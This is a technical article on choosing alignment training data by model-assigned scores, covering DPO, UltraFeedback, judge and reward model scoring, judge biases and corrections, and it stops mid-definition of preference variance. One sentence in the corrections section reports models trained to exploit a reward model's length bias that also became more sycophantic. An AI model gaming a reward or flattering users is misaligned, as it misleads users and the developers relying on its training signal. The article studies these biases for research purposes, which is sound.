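# Selecting Alignment Training Data with Model-Judged Scores

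## Preference data and the human labels that scores replace

Preference training comes late in building a language model, when the model can already predict text and, usually, follow instructions. Developers show it pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and adjust it to produce answers like the better one more often. Much of what people mean when they call a chat model "aligned" depends on this stage.

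The labels in preference data originally came from people. Human labeling is slow and expensive, so researchers have turned to models that score each answer, and have begun using those scores to choose which prompts and answer pairs to train on. Their selection rules conflict. Some keep prompts whose answers all score well, while others keep prompts whose answers have widely different scores, and researchers report good results with both. Comparing the rules requires knowing how training uses a pair and whose judgment its label reflects.

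### One preference pair, and what DPO does with it

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Suppose the prompt is "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Everest?" One response gives about 70 °C, with the explanation that thin air lowers the boiling point, and the other gives 100 °C. An annotator labels the first as chosen. This label doesn't show how much better the first response is, or whether either response is good.

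The older way to use such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers fit a reward model, a network that outputs one number per response, so that chosen responses get higher numbers than rejected ones. They then use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards high-reward responses, with a penalty for straying from its starting point. The first step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two rewards:

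$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected response, and $r$ is the reward. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Whatever the reward, the best model under the penalized objective has a simple form: take the starting model, multiply each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale. Solving that expression for the reward gives

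$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

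The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to a response. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of that model from before preference training. The constant $\beta$ controls how close training keeps the model to the reference, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs in the dataset. Each $\beta \log \rho(y)$ is an implicit reward, written $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ below. It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if less probable.

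The gradient of the loss, which determines each update, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The last bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The $\sigma$ factor in front scales the step. It is 0.88 when the rejected response's implicit reward leads by 2, 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, 0.12 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 0.007 when it leads by 5. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore contributes almost nothing. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use this behavior to select data in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps.

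A large gradient does not prove that an example is useful, because the factor in the formula is largest for pairs that the model ranks opposite to the label, and some of those labels are wrong. The gap in the formula is a gap in implicit reward, which is zero for every pair at the start of training because the model and its reference are identical. A pair that an outside scorer rates as lopsided therefore starts with the same factor as a close call, and the factor shrinks only as the model learns to separate the two responses. Any argument that a large score gap means a small gradient has to show how the scorer's gaps relate to the model's implicit reward gaps.

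*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model and defines a response's reward as $\beta$ times its average log-probability per token, so the chosen and rejected responses already have different rewards at the first training step. It also subtracts a target margin $\gamma$ inside the logistic function, so the factor that scales a pair's gradient falls below one half only when the chosen response's reward exceeds the rejected one's by more than $\gamma$.

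### UltraFeedback and its labels

The *UltraFeedback* dataset (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) appears often in work on selection by score. Its 63,967 prompts come from six public datasets, and each was given to four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. It included several sizes of the same model series so that similar writing styles would appear at different levels of quality and a reward model could not rely on style to judge quality.

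GPT-4 then graded every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To keep the grades consistent, the researchers put all four responses into a single prompt, described what each grade meant, and required a written rationale.

DPO trains on pairs of responses, but UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the usual conversion, which takes the highest-scoring response as chosen and picks the rejected one at random from the other three. This gives 61,100 training pairs, which were used to train the open model Zephyr-7B-β. Because the rejected response is picked at random, it may be a close runner-up or the worst of the four, which is one reason to expect some pairs to be more useful for training than others.

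GPT-4, not human annotators, supplied the grades in UltraFeedback. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless call them "original human annotations" and present training on a selected tenth of them as a way to save human effort. The experiment may still be sound, but its results apply to GPT-4's labels. Qi and colleagues correctly list UltraFeedback as synthetic.

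Cui and colleagues also checked how closely GPT-4's preferences match human ones. They took 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from chat benchmarks, and asked three students to mark each as a win, tie or loss. GPT-4 agreed with an individual annotator 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. The annotators agreed with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators' majority vote 68.6% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 matches a typical annotator's judgments at least as well as another annotator does. The human labels are also noisy, since two annotators comparing the same answers disagreed more than 40% of the time.

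### Choosing, labeling and judging

In preference training, a model can choose which prompts or responses to annotate, supply the labels, and judge the trained model at the end. Replacing people in one of these jobs does not replace them in the others, so a claim about "human data" or "no annotation" is hard to interpret without knowing which job it refers to.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), thirty open models answer each prompt. An ensemble of small reward predictors, which the researchers retrain as labels come in, picks two responses based on predicted reward and the ensemble's uncertainty. A large language model then grades both on UltraFeedback's four criteria, and the response with the higher average becomes the chosen one. A judge model also scores one of the four benchmarks the researchers use to test the result. The judge lets them compare selection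 methods cheaply and at scale, but they write that they do not mean to fully replace human preference judgments.

Preference pairs can be labeled without a scorer. The open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 were trained on pairs that match an answer from a large model with one from a small model of the same family, with the large model's answer assumed to be better. Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 used judge-scored pairs instead.

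The judging job usually falls to a few public benchmarks, whose standard settings Meng and colleagues list:

- MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, and a GPT-4 judge grades each answer from 1 to 10.
- AlpacaEval has 805 questions. In version 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo itself wrote, and a "length-controlled" win rate corrects for the advantage that longer answers enjoy.
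- Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4.

The table also includes *Dataset Cartography for Large Language Model Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which sorts prompts by how closely the responses resemble an answer from GPT-4o.

| Study | Chooses the data | Supplies the label | Judges the result |
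|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, main experiments | Reward model | The same reward model | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard |
| Guo and colleagues, selected tenth of UltraFeedback | Reward model | GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard |
| Lee and colleagues, main experiments | Similarity to a GPT-4o answer | GPT-4 | MT-Bench and others |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Ensemble of reward predictors | Judge model | AlpacaEval 2 and three others |

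People do none of the work in any row.

### What "without human annotation" leaves in place

Lee and colleagues describe their method as finding good data "without requiring explicit annotations." This is accurate in the narrow sense that nobody has to label the new examples before selection, but human judgment still enters at an earlier stage.

Reward models learn from preference labels. In the standard procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, people compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Some reward models learn from labels supplied by another model, but that model itself learned from human labels. Judge models also depend on human preferences. Qi and colleagues note that RLHF was pivotal in fine-tuning GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. A grade from GPT-4 therefore draws on comparisons that people made for OpenAI, under instructions that the user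 of the grade did not write.

Cui and colleagues trained a reward model, UltraRM, once on UltraFeedback alone and once with three human preference datasets mixed in. Adding the human data raised average accuracy on four human-labeled test sets from 66.8% to 71.0%, but three of those test sets came from the same sources as the added data. On the fourth, WebGPT, which neither version had trained on, accuracy only rose from 65.1% to 65.2%. The human labels seem to have helped the model predict the preferences of particular groups of labelers on particular tasks, but helped little on a new task. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one comparison with one reward model.

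Researchers also check model judges against human judgments. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong judge models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with each other. AlpacaEval's developers validated it against 20,000 human annotations, according to *RainbowPO* (2024), and *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement between Arena-Hard and the rankings from Chatbot Arena's human votes. These checks measure a judge's overall agreement with people, so they do not show that its verdict is right for a given pair, or for a model whose training data a similar judge selected.

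### From dataset cartography to scored responses

The idea of sorting examples by an average and a spread is older than DPO. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, developed it for classification, where every example has one correct label. They trained the language model RoBERTa-large for $E$ epochs, or passes through the data, and after each epoch $e$ recorded $p_{i,e}$, the probability that the model gave to the correct label of example $i$. The mean of those probabilities is the example's confidence and their standard deviation is its variability:

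$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_{i,e} \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_{i,e} - \mu_i\big)^2}$$

Plotting confidence against variability gives a map with three regions. Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability, hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous examples have high variability.

The team then trained new models on a third of the data at a time. On WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles about what a blank in a sentence refers to, training on the most ambiguous third gave 78.7% accuracy on the dataset's own validation set, compared with 79.7% for the full data and 73.3% for a random third. On a separate test of the same skill, the most ambiguous third beat the full data, 87.6% to 86.0%. The third with the highest confidence did worse than the random third on both. With less than a quarter of the data,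 training on only the most ambiguous examples failed, but replacing some of them with easy examples fixed the problem. Many of the hard-to-learn examples had wrong labels.

Lee and colleagues adapted the map to preference data as the Alignment Data Map, changing what its two axes measure. The original map plots the average and spread for each example across successive points in one model's training. The Alignment Data Map instead calculates them across the candidate responses to each prompt. Different models write these responses, and an outside procedure scores each one once. The new map needs neither a correct label nor a training run, so researchers can draw it before anyone annotates the data.

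The map also no longer measures the model in training. High variability originally marked an example on which that model's predictions varied. High spread now marks a prompt where some responses score well above others, and a pair of responses from such a prompt may be among the easiest for the model to rank. A low average, which once suggested a wrong label, now suggests that most models answered the prompt badly or in a way the scorer does not reward. The 2020 finding in favor of high-variability examples therefore does not support keeping high-spread prompts. Lee and colleagues got their best results from prompts with low spread and a high average.

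## Scoring the candidate responses

Selecting data by average and spread requires a score for every response. The score can come from a judge model, a reward model, a comparison with a reference answer, or the probabilities of a preference-trained model. These scorers differ in cost, the access they require, and the comparisons their scores support. Spread and score gaps depend only on differences between responses to the same prompt, but an average is useful only if a score of 4 means roughly the same thing for a coding question as for a poem request.

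### Grades from a judge model

To get a grade, a developer sends a judge model the prompt, the response and a description of a scale, then reads the number in the reply. GPT-4 graded the responses in UltraFeedback this way, and Lee and colleagues average the grades on the dataset's four criteria into one score per response. The developer needs only text access to the judge, so it can be a closed model, and can change the criteria by rewriting the instructions.

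Whole-number grades often tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models grade pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark whose pairs each have a known better response. On a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o gave both responses the same grade in 17% of pairs, and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. On a scale from 1 to 99, the rates were 20% and 24%, so a finer scale does not reliably reduce ties. Prompts also tie when they are selected by the variance of their grades. Two grades on a 1-to-5 scale can only have a variance of 0, 0.25, 1, 2.25 or 4, so many prompts have the same variance and a cutoff has to divide them arbitrarily.

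The judge's final grade discards information. Before it writes the grade, the model assigns a probability to each possible number, and the expected grade uses all of them:

$$\bar s(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k \; p(k \mid x,y)$$

Suppose the judge gives response A a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives response B a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely grade is 4 for both, but the expected grades are 4.4 and 3.6. Keeping only the most likely grade discards this difference, and *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies such loss of information as a main cause of inconsistent judge scores. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the expected grade or verdict beat the most likely one in 92 of 120 cases. For single grades on RewardBench, using the expected grade raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. When GPT-4o's most likely grades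 tied, the expected grade was higher for the better response 72% of the time.

This method needs token probabilities, which some services restrict. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) could get probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it assigned any missing grade a floor probability of 0.00001. It also had to locate the token containing the grade, because a judge that reasons before grading may write other digits first.

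### Scores from a reward model

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a linear layer to a language model. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen response wins:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A reward model scores a response in one pass through the network. Its output is continuous, so exact ties are rare. The developer needs the reward model's weights, or a service that hosts it, but doesn't need access to a frontier model.

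When a reward model is trained on preference pairs, its loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 3 to the score of every response to one prompt would not change the loss. Preference pairs therefore do not teach the model which prompts have good responses overall. Its scores may still be comparable across prompts if it has learned general features of good answers, but the training objective does not guarantee this.

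Reward models can also favor familiar phrasing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that they are sensitive to the styles of particular model families, which dominate the open preference datasets used in training. A simple linear correction cannot remove this bias because style and content are hard to separate. In a dataset like UltraFeedback, where different models wrote the candidates, score differences caused by this bias can be mistaken for differences in quality.

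### Similarity to a reference answer

For their main experiments, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o, in its November 2024 version, answer each prompt. A small embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, then turned that answer $y^*$ and each candidate $y$ into vectors meant to represent their meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{e(y)\cdot e(y^*)}{\lVert e(y)\rVert \, \lVert e(y^*)\rVert}$$

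A candidate with the same wording as the reference scores 1. The strong model writes only one answer per prompt, regardless of the number of candidates, and the developer doesn't need the model's weights or token probabilities.

The score measures resemblance to GPT-4o's answer, not quality. If a user asks for a good first novel to read in Spanish and GPT-4o suggests one book, an equally good suggestion of another will score lower. The false statement "water boils at 100 °C on Everest" shares nearly all its words with the correct one, so its embedding may lie close to the reference. Responses also lose points for improving on GPT-4o's answer and gain them for repeating its mistakes. Length can affect the score too, because a correct three-sentence reply contains material that a two-word reference lacks. Lee and colleagues do not report the size of any of these effects.

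Similarity also depends on the kind of prompt. Good answers to a factual question tend to be alike, but a creative request can have good answers with little in common. A high average similarity may therefore indicate that a prompt has one obvious answer or that its responses are good.

### The implicit reward

To use DPO's implicit reward as a score, a developer passes the response through the trained model and its reference model and compares the log-probabilities of its tokens $y_t$:

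$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \Big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

If a response has a total log-probability of −85 under the reference model and −80 under the trained model, and $\beta$ is 0.1, its score is 0.1 × (−80 + 85) = 0.5. This method doesn't need a judge model, but the developer needs both sets of weights, or at least a way to get token probabilities for text they choose. A longer response adds more terms to the sum, so its score can be further from zero in either direction.

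The average of this score does not measure quality. For responses sampled from the reference model, it works out as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] = -\beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities differ on that prompt. The average is never above zero, and it comes closest to zero where training changed the model least. A rule that kept prompts with a high average implicit reward would keep those that preference training had barely affected, whether their responses were good or bad. The implicit reward is better suited to score gaps, which is how Qi and colleagues use it.

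An implicit reward model is less reliable than a separate reward model, even for ranking two responses. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two using the same data, loss function and starting model, so that only the way of computing the reward differed. The implicit version often generalized worse, especially when responses were worded differently from those in training. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also found that it consistently performed worse, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

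### How to prompt a judge

A judge can grade each response alone or compare two side by side. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better at comparing, with 90.5% accuracy on RewardBench against 88.0% for single grades. Llama-3.1-8B did better with single grades, at 79.3% against 76.8% for its best comparison setup. Comparing also takes more calls, since four responses need only four grades but form six pairs, or twelve calls if each pair is checked in both orders. A comparison shows only which response is better, so it can supply a label but not an average score. UltraFeedback's method falls between the two, since GPT-4 saw all four responses in one prompt but graded each on an absolute scale.

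The next decision is whether to ask for one overall grade or several separate ones. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare about 50,000 response pairs, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and specificity. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time about which response had more of a given attribute. Agreement was lower on some important attributes, such as the correctness of the final answer (66.0%). Much of the remaining disagreement came from how judges weighed the attributes. Learning new weights from reference labels, which came from people, models or benchmark rules, raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%.

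Separate criteria therefore help most when a developer has some labels to set the weights. Averaging four criteria equally, as UltraFeedback users do, also sets weights, and no single set of weights fits every dataset. Cao and colleagues found that human or model annotators favored the wordier response in one preference dataset and the less wordy one in another.

Adding a rubric, a written list of criteria with a score for each, has had small effects. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges against human choices on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. A five-part rubric changed their agreement with people by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant.

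Whether a judge should reason before giving its verdict seems to depend on how its output is read. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 65.2% in Soumik's test, which took the verdict from the text. Wang and colleagues got better results without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases, but those 30 used expected scores, which average the possible grades weighted by their token probabilities. Once a model has written an argument for a 4, it puts nearly all its probability on 4, so the expected score adds little information. Developers can reasonably skip the reasoning for single grades if they can see token probabilities, but should probably try it if they see only text.

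When probabilities are unavailable, a developer can also get a finer score by asking for the grade several times, with some randomness in the output, and taking the average. This average approaches the expected grade as the number of calls grows. In Wang and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's grades on the 1-to-9 scale had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points without reasoning, so the average of four independent grades would have a standard error of about 0.4. Averaging reduces only this random variation. If a judge consistently overrates long answers, their average scores will be just as inflated.

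### What scoring costs

| Scorer | Access needed | Work for one prompt with four responses |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Text access, plus token probabilities for expected grades | Four graded replies, or one reply that grades all four |
| Reward model | Model weights or a hosting service | Four passes through the model |
| Reference-based score | Text access to a strong model, plus a small embedding model | One written answer and five embeddings |
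| Implicit reward | Weights of the trained model and its reference | Eight passes, four through each model |

Lee and colleagues put the cost of a human preference label at about $0.67 and that of a reference score at about $0.005. They took the human figure from a 2024 paper by another team, and the model figure reflects the price of a GPT-4o version from late 2024, so the ratio of more than 100 to 1 is only a rough guide to current prices. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They paid $77.81 to have GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each grade 2,000 responses, or about four cents per response, and estimated that three human annotators per response would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

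How much money selection saves depends on whether people or a model label the selected prompts. Scoring 1,000 prompts at $0.005 each and paying people to label the best third costs about $228, against $670 for labeling all of them. But Soumik puts the cost of a comparison by Gemini 2.5 Flash at about $0.001, even with two calls per pair. At that price, labeling one pair for each of the 1,000 prompts costs $1, less than the $5 spent on reference scores. With model labels this cheap, selection is worthwhile only if it improves training results or shortens training runs.

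### How well scores match people's choices

Lee and colleagues checked their reference-based scores against Preference-Dissection, a set of about 5,200 response pairs from Chatbot Arena with human choices. The response that people chose had the higher score in about 68% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4's 68.6% agreement with the annotators' majority in the UltraFeedback check is a stronger result, because ties were a third possible answer there.

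Judges in 2026 studies agreed with people at similar rates on open-ended questions. With a plain prompt, Soumik's five judges agreed with people between 58.0% and 66.0% of the time, with ties again allowed, and the best setup reached 71.0%. Three judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) matched human choices about 70% of the time but matched one another about 80%. Judges evidently share some errors, so agreement from a second judge confirms a judgment less strongly than agreement from a person.

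Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among annotators, since no single score can match all of them. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain when predicting a particular user's preferences. Newer judges do much better when there is a fact to check. In *OSReward* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 was right 89.7% of the time about whether a computer-use agent had completed its task. That result is weak evidence of how well it would judge preferences between two acceptable answers.

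Reward models lead general-purpose judges on the standard benchmarks. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 at 84.1% on RewardBench 2, compared with 64.9% for GPT-4o as a judge. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives 87.6% for a Skywork model of the same size and 73.2% for the open model Qwen3-32B. Live human votes are harder to predict. In *DualEval* (2026), which used arena prompts with a clear human winner, a public reward model picked that winner in 57% of coding pairs and 71% of math pairs, and a proprietary model did so in 74% and 88%. The public model may not be a benchmark leader, but its low figures are a reason to test a reward model on votes from the intended users before relying on its benchmark rank.

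Such a test needs human labels, but choosing carefully which examples to label can reduce the number needed. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) first has several other models score the whole dataset. It then draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one on which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the full dataset. People label only that subset. The method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random sampling to estimate the judge's reliability equally accurately.

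### Biases and their sizes

Soumik measured several biases with pairs built to be equal in quality, so that the right verdict was always a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the response with a given feature minus the share against it. It is 0 for an unbiased judge and 1 for a judge that always picks the response with the feature. In the length test, the longer response was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts. In the style test, one response used Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other gave the same content as plain prose. The last two columns show agreement with people on MT-Bench, first with a plain prompt and then with a setup that combines a rubric, reasoning and both response orders.

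| Judge | Bias towards length | Bias towards Markdown | Agreement, plain prompt | Agreement, combined setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

On average, formatting had the largest effect for four of the five judges, and for Llama its effect was close to that of length. Two human annotators also preferred formatting, but less strongly than most judges did. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on a small sample of 30 pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

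The order in which a judge sees two responses still matters when the responses differ and the choice is close. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the second response more than 60% of the time on real pairs in random order, while people picked it half the time. Soumik calls position bias negligible, at 0.04 or less, but that test is easy to pass because it showed judges two identical responses and let them declare a tie.

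Self-preference is harder to measure, because a strong model's own answer may actually be better. Yang and colleagues compared only pairs of answers whose average grades from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted the rate at which it chose a designated answer when neither was its own. Across 20 models, the result ranged from −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which favored other models' answers, to +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat. It was significantly positive for eight models and significantly negative for nine. The two graders' scores for the same response differed by 0.54 points on average, so some pairs within the 0.25 limit probably differed in quality. Self-preference varies so much between models that a developer should measure it for the judge in use, especially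 if models from the judge's family generated some of the candidates.

### Corrections

The simplest correction for position bias is to have the judge compare the two responses twice, in opposite orders, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Combined with a rubric and reasoning, this produced the gains in the table. On LLMBar, a benchmark whose worse answers are superficially appealing, swapping alone lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the labels from 73.4% to 62.3%. LLMBar has no true ties, so every conflict recorded as a tie counts as an error.

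Telling a judge to ignore length rarely changes its verdicts. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, gave four open judges this instruction, and at least 97% of verdicts stayed the same. Changing the judge's task works better. Yang and colleagues had judges pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% among the models with a strong bias.

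Multicalibration corrects the judge's confidence after the fact. A judge is calibrated if, among the pairs where it is 70% confident in the first response, people choose the first response 70% of the time. Multicalibration requires this within many groups at once, such as pairs whose first response is longer. With $Y = 1$ when a person prefers the first response and $f(X)$ as the judge's confidence in it, the condition is

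$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y - f(X) \;\big|\; g(X) = 1,\; f(X) \in I\,\big]\,\big| \approx 0$$

for every group $g$ and every confidence range $I$. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this with human-labeled pairs. An algorithm looks at the judge's confidence and at the difference between the two responses' embeddings, searches for regions where the confidence is systematically off, and adjusts it there. The median reduction in error was 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for favoring the judge's own model family. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Naming the groups in advance reduced the length error by about another third. The method works on comparisons, so it can improve labels, but it does not yet apply to the single grades behind an average score.

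A judge's internal activations may predict human labels more accurately than its verdicts do. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict human labels from the activations of 50 open models. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the judges' verdicts matched the labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the probes reached 84.6%. Much of that gain came from length, since always choosing the shorter response scores 79.9% on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%.

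The probes' advantage nearly disappears on ordinary chat data. They scored 63.1% on Chatbot Arena pairs, against 61.6% for verdicts averaged over both orders, and they gave no advantage in two tasks where judges graded single answers against a rubric. Because probes also require open weights and human labels, they offer little for scoring candidates in a dataset like UltraFeedback.

Fixing one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews work in which a model trained to exploit only a reward model's bias toward longer responses also became more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with the user. Training a model to exploit only the bias toward sycophancy also made its responses longer. A developer who corrects for length should then remeasure the other biases.

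### Why agreement rates can mislead selection

An agreement rate counts every error equally, but selection is sensitive to systematic errors. Suppose two scorers each agree with people on 70% of pairs, but one errs at random while the other overrates formatted responses. Keeping the prompts with the highest average scores from the random scorer yields a noisy sample with no slant. If the other scorer is used, the subset fills with formatted responses, and the model trained on it learns to format. That scorer also distorts the spread of scores, since a prompt with one formatted response and three plain ones appears to have a wide range of quality.

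A judge's rate of agreement with people is a poor guide to such a slant, as Soumik's table shows. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o agree with people almost equally often, at 66.0% and 65.0%, yet their biases towards Markdown are 0.76 and 0.10. The combined setup raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points, while its bias towards Markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people preferred stories by reasoning models 55.2% of the time, and the judge preferred them 98.3% of the time. Overall agreement was 64.9%, which would not look alarming by itself, but selecting stories with that judge would remove nearly all stories by the other models.

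Pairwise agreement also cannot test whether a prompt's average score is accurate. It depends only on which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, so adding the same amount to every score for one prompt leaves agreement unchanged but may move that prompt from the bottom of the ranking by average to the top. The 68% figure therefore supports using reference scores to compare responses within a prompt, but it does not show that prompts with higher average similarity have better responses. Lee and colleagues offer indirect evidence that averages are somewhat informative, since the high-average group gave the best training results whether the scores came from a judge, a reward model or reference similarity. A direct test would ask people to rate responses to different prompts on one scale and compare those ratings with the scorer's averages.

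## Grouping examples by the average and spread of their scores

After scoring, each prompt has a short list of scores, one per candidate response, such as 9, 8, 2 and 3. A selection rule keeps or drops the prompt based on one or two statistics calculated from that list. The average has one standard definition, but spread has several, and two of them can rank the same prompts in opposite orders.

### Average, variance and score gap

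Suppose a prompt has $n$ candidate responses with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Their average and variance are

$$\bar s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \qquad\qquad v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s_i - \bar s\big)^2$$

The score gap between two responses is the difference between their scores. A prompt's largest gap, $g$, is its best score minus its worst.

With only two responses, each score lies $g/2$ from the average, so

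$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\tfrac{g}{2}\big)^2 + \big(\tfrac{g}{2}\big)^2\Big] = \big(\tfrac{g}{2}\big)^2$$

Scores of 9 and 5 have a gap of 4 and a variance of 4, while scores of 9 and 8 have a gap of 1 and a variance of 0.25. With two scores per prompt, a larger gap always means a larger variance, so sorting prompts by either gives the same order.

With more than two responses per prompt, ranking prompts by variance can give a different order from ranking them by largest gap, because the middle scores affect the variance but not the largest gap. Scores of 10, 6, 6 and 2 have a largest gap of 8 and a variance of 8. Scores of 9, 9, 2 and 2 have a smaller gap, 7, but a larger variance, 12.25. For four responses with largest gap $g$, the variance ranges from $g^2/8$ to $g^2/4$, so two prompts with the same largest gap can differ in variance by up to a factor of two.

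The variance is also half the average squared gap over all ordered pairs of responses, counting each response paired with itself:

$$v = \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_i - s_j\big)^2$$

It therefore depends only on differences between scores.

### Preference variance

Guo and colleagues measure spread with preference variance, or PVar. They convert each gap between two rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$ into the Bradley–Terry probability that the first response beats the second, then take the variance of those probabilities:

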